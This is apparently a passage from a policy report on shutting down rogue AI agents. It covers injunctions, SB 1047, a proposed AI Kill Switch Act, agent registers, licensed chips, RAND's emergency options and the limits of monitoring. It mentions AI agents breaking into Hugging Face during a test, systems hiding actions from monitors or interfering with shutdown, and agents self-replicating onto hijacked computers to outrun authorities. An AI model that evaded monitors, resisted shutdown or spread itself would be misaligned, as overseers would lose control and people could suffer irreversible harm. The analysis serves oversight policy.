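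A judge can also issue an injunction before trial, but only if the plaintiff shows that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. This requirement protects companies from losing a product because of speculation, but it also makes it hard to stop an agent whose danger is still speculative. Courts have moved faster against botnets (networks of hijacked computers), issuing emergency orders even when nobody had identified the operators. The same approach could work against Finch after Dana's disappearance, once investigators had found the server.

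California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of training, the model itself and every modified version they controlled. It would not have required them to shut down copies that other people had downloaded and controlled. Some operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to enact a full shutdown. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

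### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require some companies to be able to stop an AI model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. It would apply to companies that sell access to an AI system, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop it.

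The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown order, a system hiding an action from its monitors, and a system pursuing a goal nobody intended. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

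Lieu argues that the bill is necessary because in June the government had to use a "blunt trade instrument" and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill would provide intermediate steps, because the Secretary's order would have to be proportionate and could be limited to one account.

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the incident that drew the most attention to it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. Most of them also ran on a research model that OpenAI had not offered to any customer. The Secretary could answer that breaking into another company is no longer a test, but OpenAI would have a reasonable argument on both points. The published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced the incident, so Congress could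 still close this gap. It would also have to decide how to treat companies that only publish weights, since the current definition covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar.

The risk of error is considerable, because a model could trigger the power by hiding one action from a monitor, even if it harmed no one. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Its customers would receive notice but could not appeal. Perez points out that the order would not expire and would set no conditions for restarting the system. Aviation regulators handle this better. In 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause, and it later specified what airlines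 had to fix before the aircraft could fly again.

A mistaken stop can also do damage that a later court victory doesn't repair. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second ban, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

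Shutdown powers also raise a civil-liberties objection. Many people use these models to read, write and look things up, so an official who can switch one off has some power over what they can say and learn. An administration could use that power against a company it disliked. A short time limit on any shutdown and a quick hearing before a judge would reduce the danger without stopping the government from acting in a real emergency.

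Representative Ted Lieu, who will chair the House Democrats' caucus, wants Congress to pass the AI kill-switch bill before the new members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Republican senator planned a separate bill in September, but that senators did not expect it to advance. Democrats won both houses in November. Trump had threatened to veto their legislation, but AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties cooperate, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

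### Knowing whose agent it is

An order to stop an agent is useless if nobody can identify the agent or who runs it. Blycha and colleagues propose a "legal kill switch" as part of their register of agents. The registrar would withdraw an agent's authority, and every service that checks the register would then refuse to deal with it. Companies already sell simpler versions for their customers' own use. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials of one agent or of a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

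Checking every action would take time and money, and an agent could still use any service that did not check. Anyone who impersonated the registrar could shut down a competitor's business, so services would have to verify who had issued each command. The register would help Omar find Dana, but it would also help a government find a journalist who used an agent to investigate that government.

Legislators could also require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. A regulator who had found Finch's server could then obtain Dana's name, and a host could refuse a customer whose agents another host had shut down. Small hosts would pay more per customer for these checks than large ones. Criminals could evade them with stolen identities or front companies, and hosts might mistakenly turn away honest customers who lack the right documents. Everyone who rents a server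 would lose some anonymity, although very few run a dangerous agent. Identity checks would be easier to justify for customers who rent enough processors to run many copies of a leading model than for somebody who hosts a small website.

Perez wants authorities to have emergency power over cloud companies and businesses that host models or carry agents' requests. An order would name the activity to stop, give reasons, expire soon unless the authority renewed it, and set conditions for restarting. These limits would address several of the problems with the Kill Switch Act. A cloud company might still struggle to separate one agent from other customers' work, and might have to look at that work to do so.

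The most ambitious proposal would build the control into the processors. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested chips that work only with a valid licence. A computer would stop if nobody renewed its licence, so an authority would not have to find the agent before acting. But a failure in the renewal system could stop a hospital's computers, and whoever issued the licences would have great power over everyone else's computing. Countries would also have to agree that all advanced chips need the mechanism, and existing versions cannot yet withstand determined attempts to bypass them.

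### Emergency plans for an agent nobody controls

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, considers three ways the United States could act alone to counter a rogue AI quickly and worldwide. It could explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics, shut down large parts of the internet, or release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer finds serious limits and risks in all three.

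The pulse is the hardest to justify, because it would damage hospitals and power grids whether or not it destroyed the agent. An internet shutdown would cut off the people trying to coordinate a response and everyone's access to news. Some governments also already have reason to want that power for censorship. The hunting AI would do less damage if it worked, but it would have to break into other people's computers and might mistake harmless software for its target. All three are options for a catastrophe and would be far out of proportion against an agent like Finch.

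RAND's *Infinite Potential* also describes an exercise that rehearsed the first decisions officials would face in a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants acted as senior US security officials, and identifying who was responsible emerged as a central need. A government that wrongly blamed a foreign state could start a conflict over an accident.

Other plans focus on preparation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights and a stronger safety culture at AI companies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests building on China's emergency-management system, which has used a single national framework since the early 2000s. Using an established system saves time, but officials trained for floods and earthquakes may not recognise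 an AI incident until it is well under way.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities keep a minimum service going without AI. They would have to pay for staff and equipment that they rarely use. But stopping an agent by mistake would do less harm, so an authority could stop one even when it was unsure. The proposal also raises fewer civil-liberties problems than the others because it gives nobody new power over users.

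### Would cutting off intermediaries be enough?

Cutting off a service that an agent depends on would probably stop most agents today. Finch cannot work without a model, a computer and some way to move money, and companies can usually interrupt at least one of these. Perez studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found none in which stopping the system was impossible even in principle. In about 80 per cent of them, however, nothing stopped the system. Cloud companies and platforms were responsible for only 34 of the 241 stops.

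The study is better evidence about ordinary AI products than about agents that resist shutdown. Most of the incidents involved systems other than agents, such as deepfakes and driver assistance. Two AI models coded the incidents and agreed only 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, and Perez settled the differences. There was usually no technical means of stopping the agents in the sample, so giving regulators more legal authority would not have been enough.

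Cutting off intermediaries fails if nobody notices the agent in time. In one of Anthropic's tests, its monitoring had ten attempts to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It never caught 20 of them, and it caught only eight every time. OpenAI now has staff pause an agent after an alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule is sensible, but it only applies if monitoring raises an alert.

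A shutdown also fails if one capable host refuses to cooperate or is outside the authority's reach. Tornado Cash's users similarly needed only one willing block builder. When the Conficker worm spread worldwide from 2008, security firms and internet registries formed a group to contain it. One participant recalled that they could not force anyone to do anything, because the members would have quit.

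An agent that copies itself could also outrun the authorities. If each copy makes *r* new copies an hour and survives for *t* hours on average, the number of copies grows when

r × t > 1.

If each copy of an agent makes another every ten hours and the authorities need 20 hours to find and stop each one, every copy will make two more before it is stopped, and the number will keep growing. If they need only five hours, each copy will make half a new one on average, and the agent will die out. Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Public weights would make this easier, because the agent would not have to steal a model first. If it ran on hijacked home computers, the authorities could not order a cloud company to shut it down and would need the help of thousands of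 owners who did not know they were hosting it.

Even a successful cut-off comes too late if the harm is already irreversible. If Finch has sent Omar's $90,000 to a fraudster, stopping Finch does not bring the money back. Perez suggests delaying some actions, for example by holding large transfers for a while and keeping deleted files recoverable. Omar could then object before the payment went through. Honest customers would have to wait as well, so Perez would limit the delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them.
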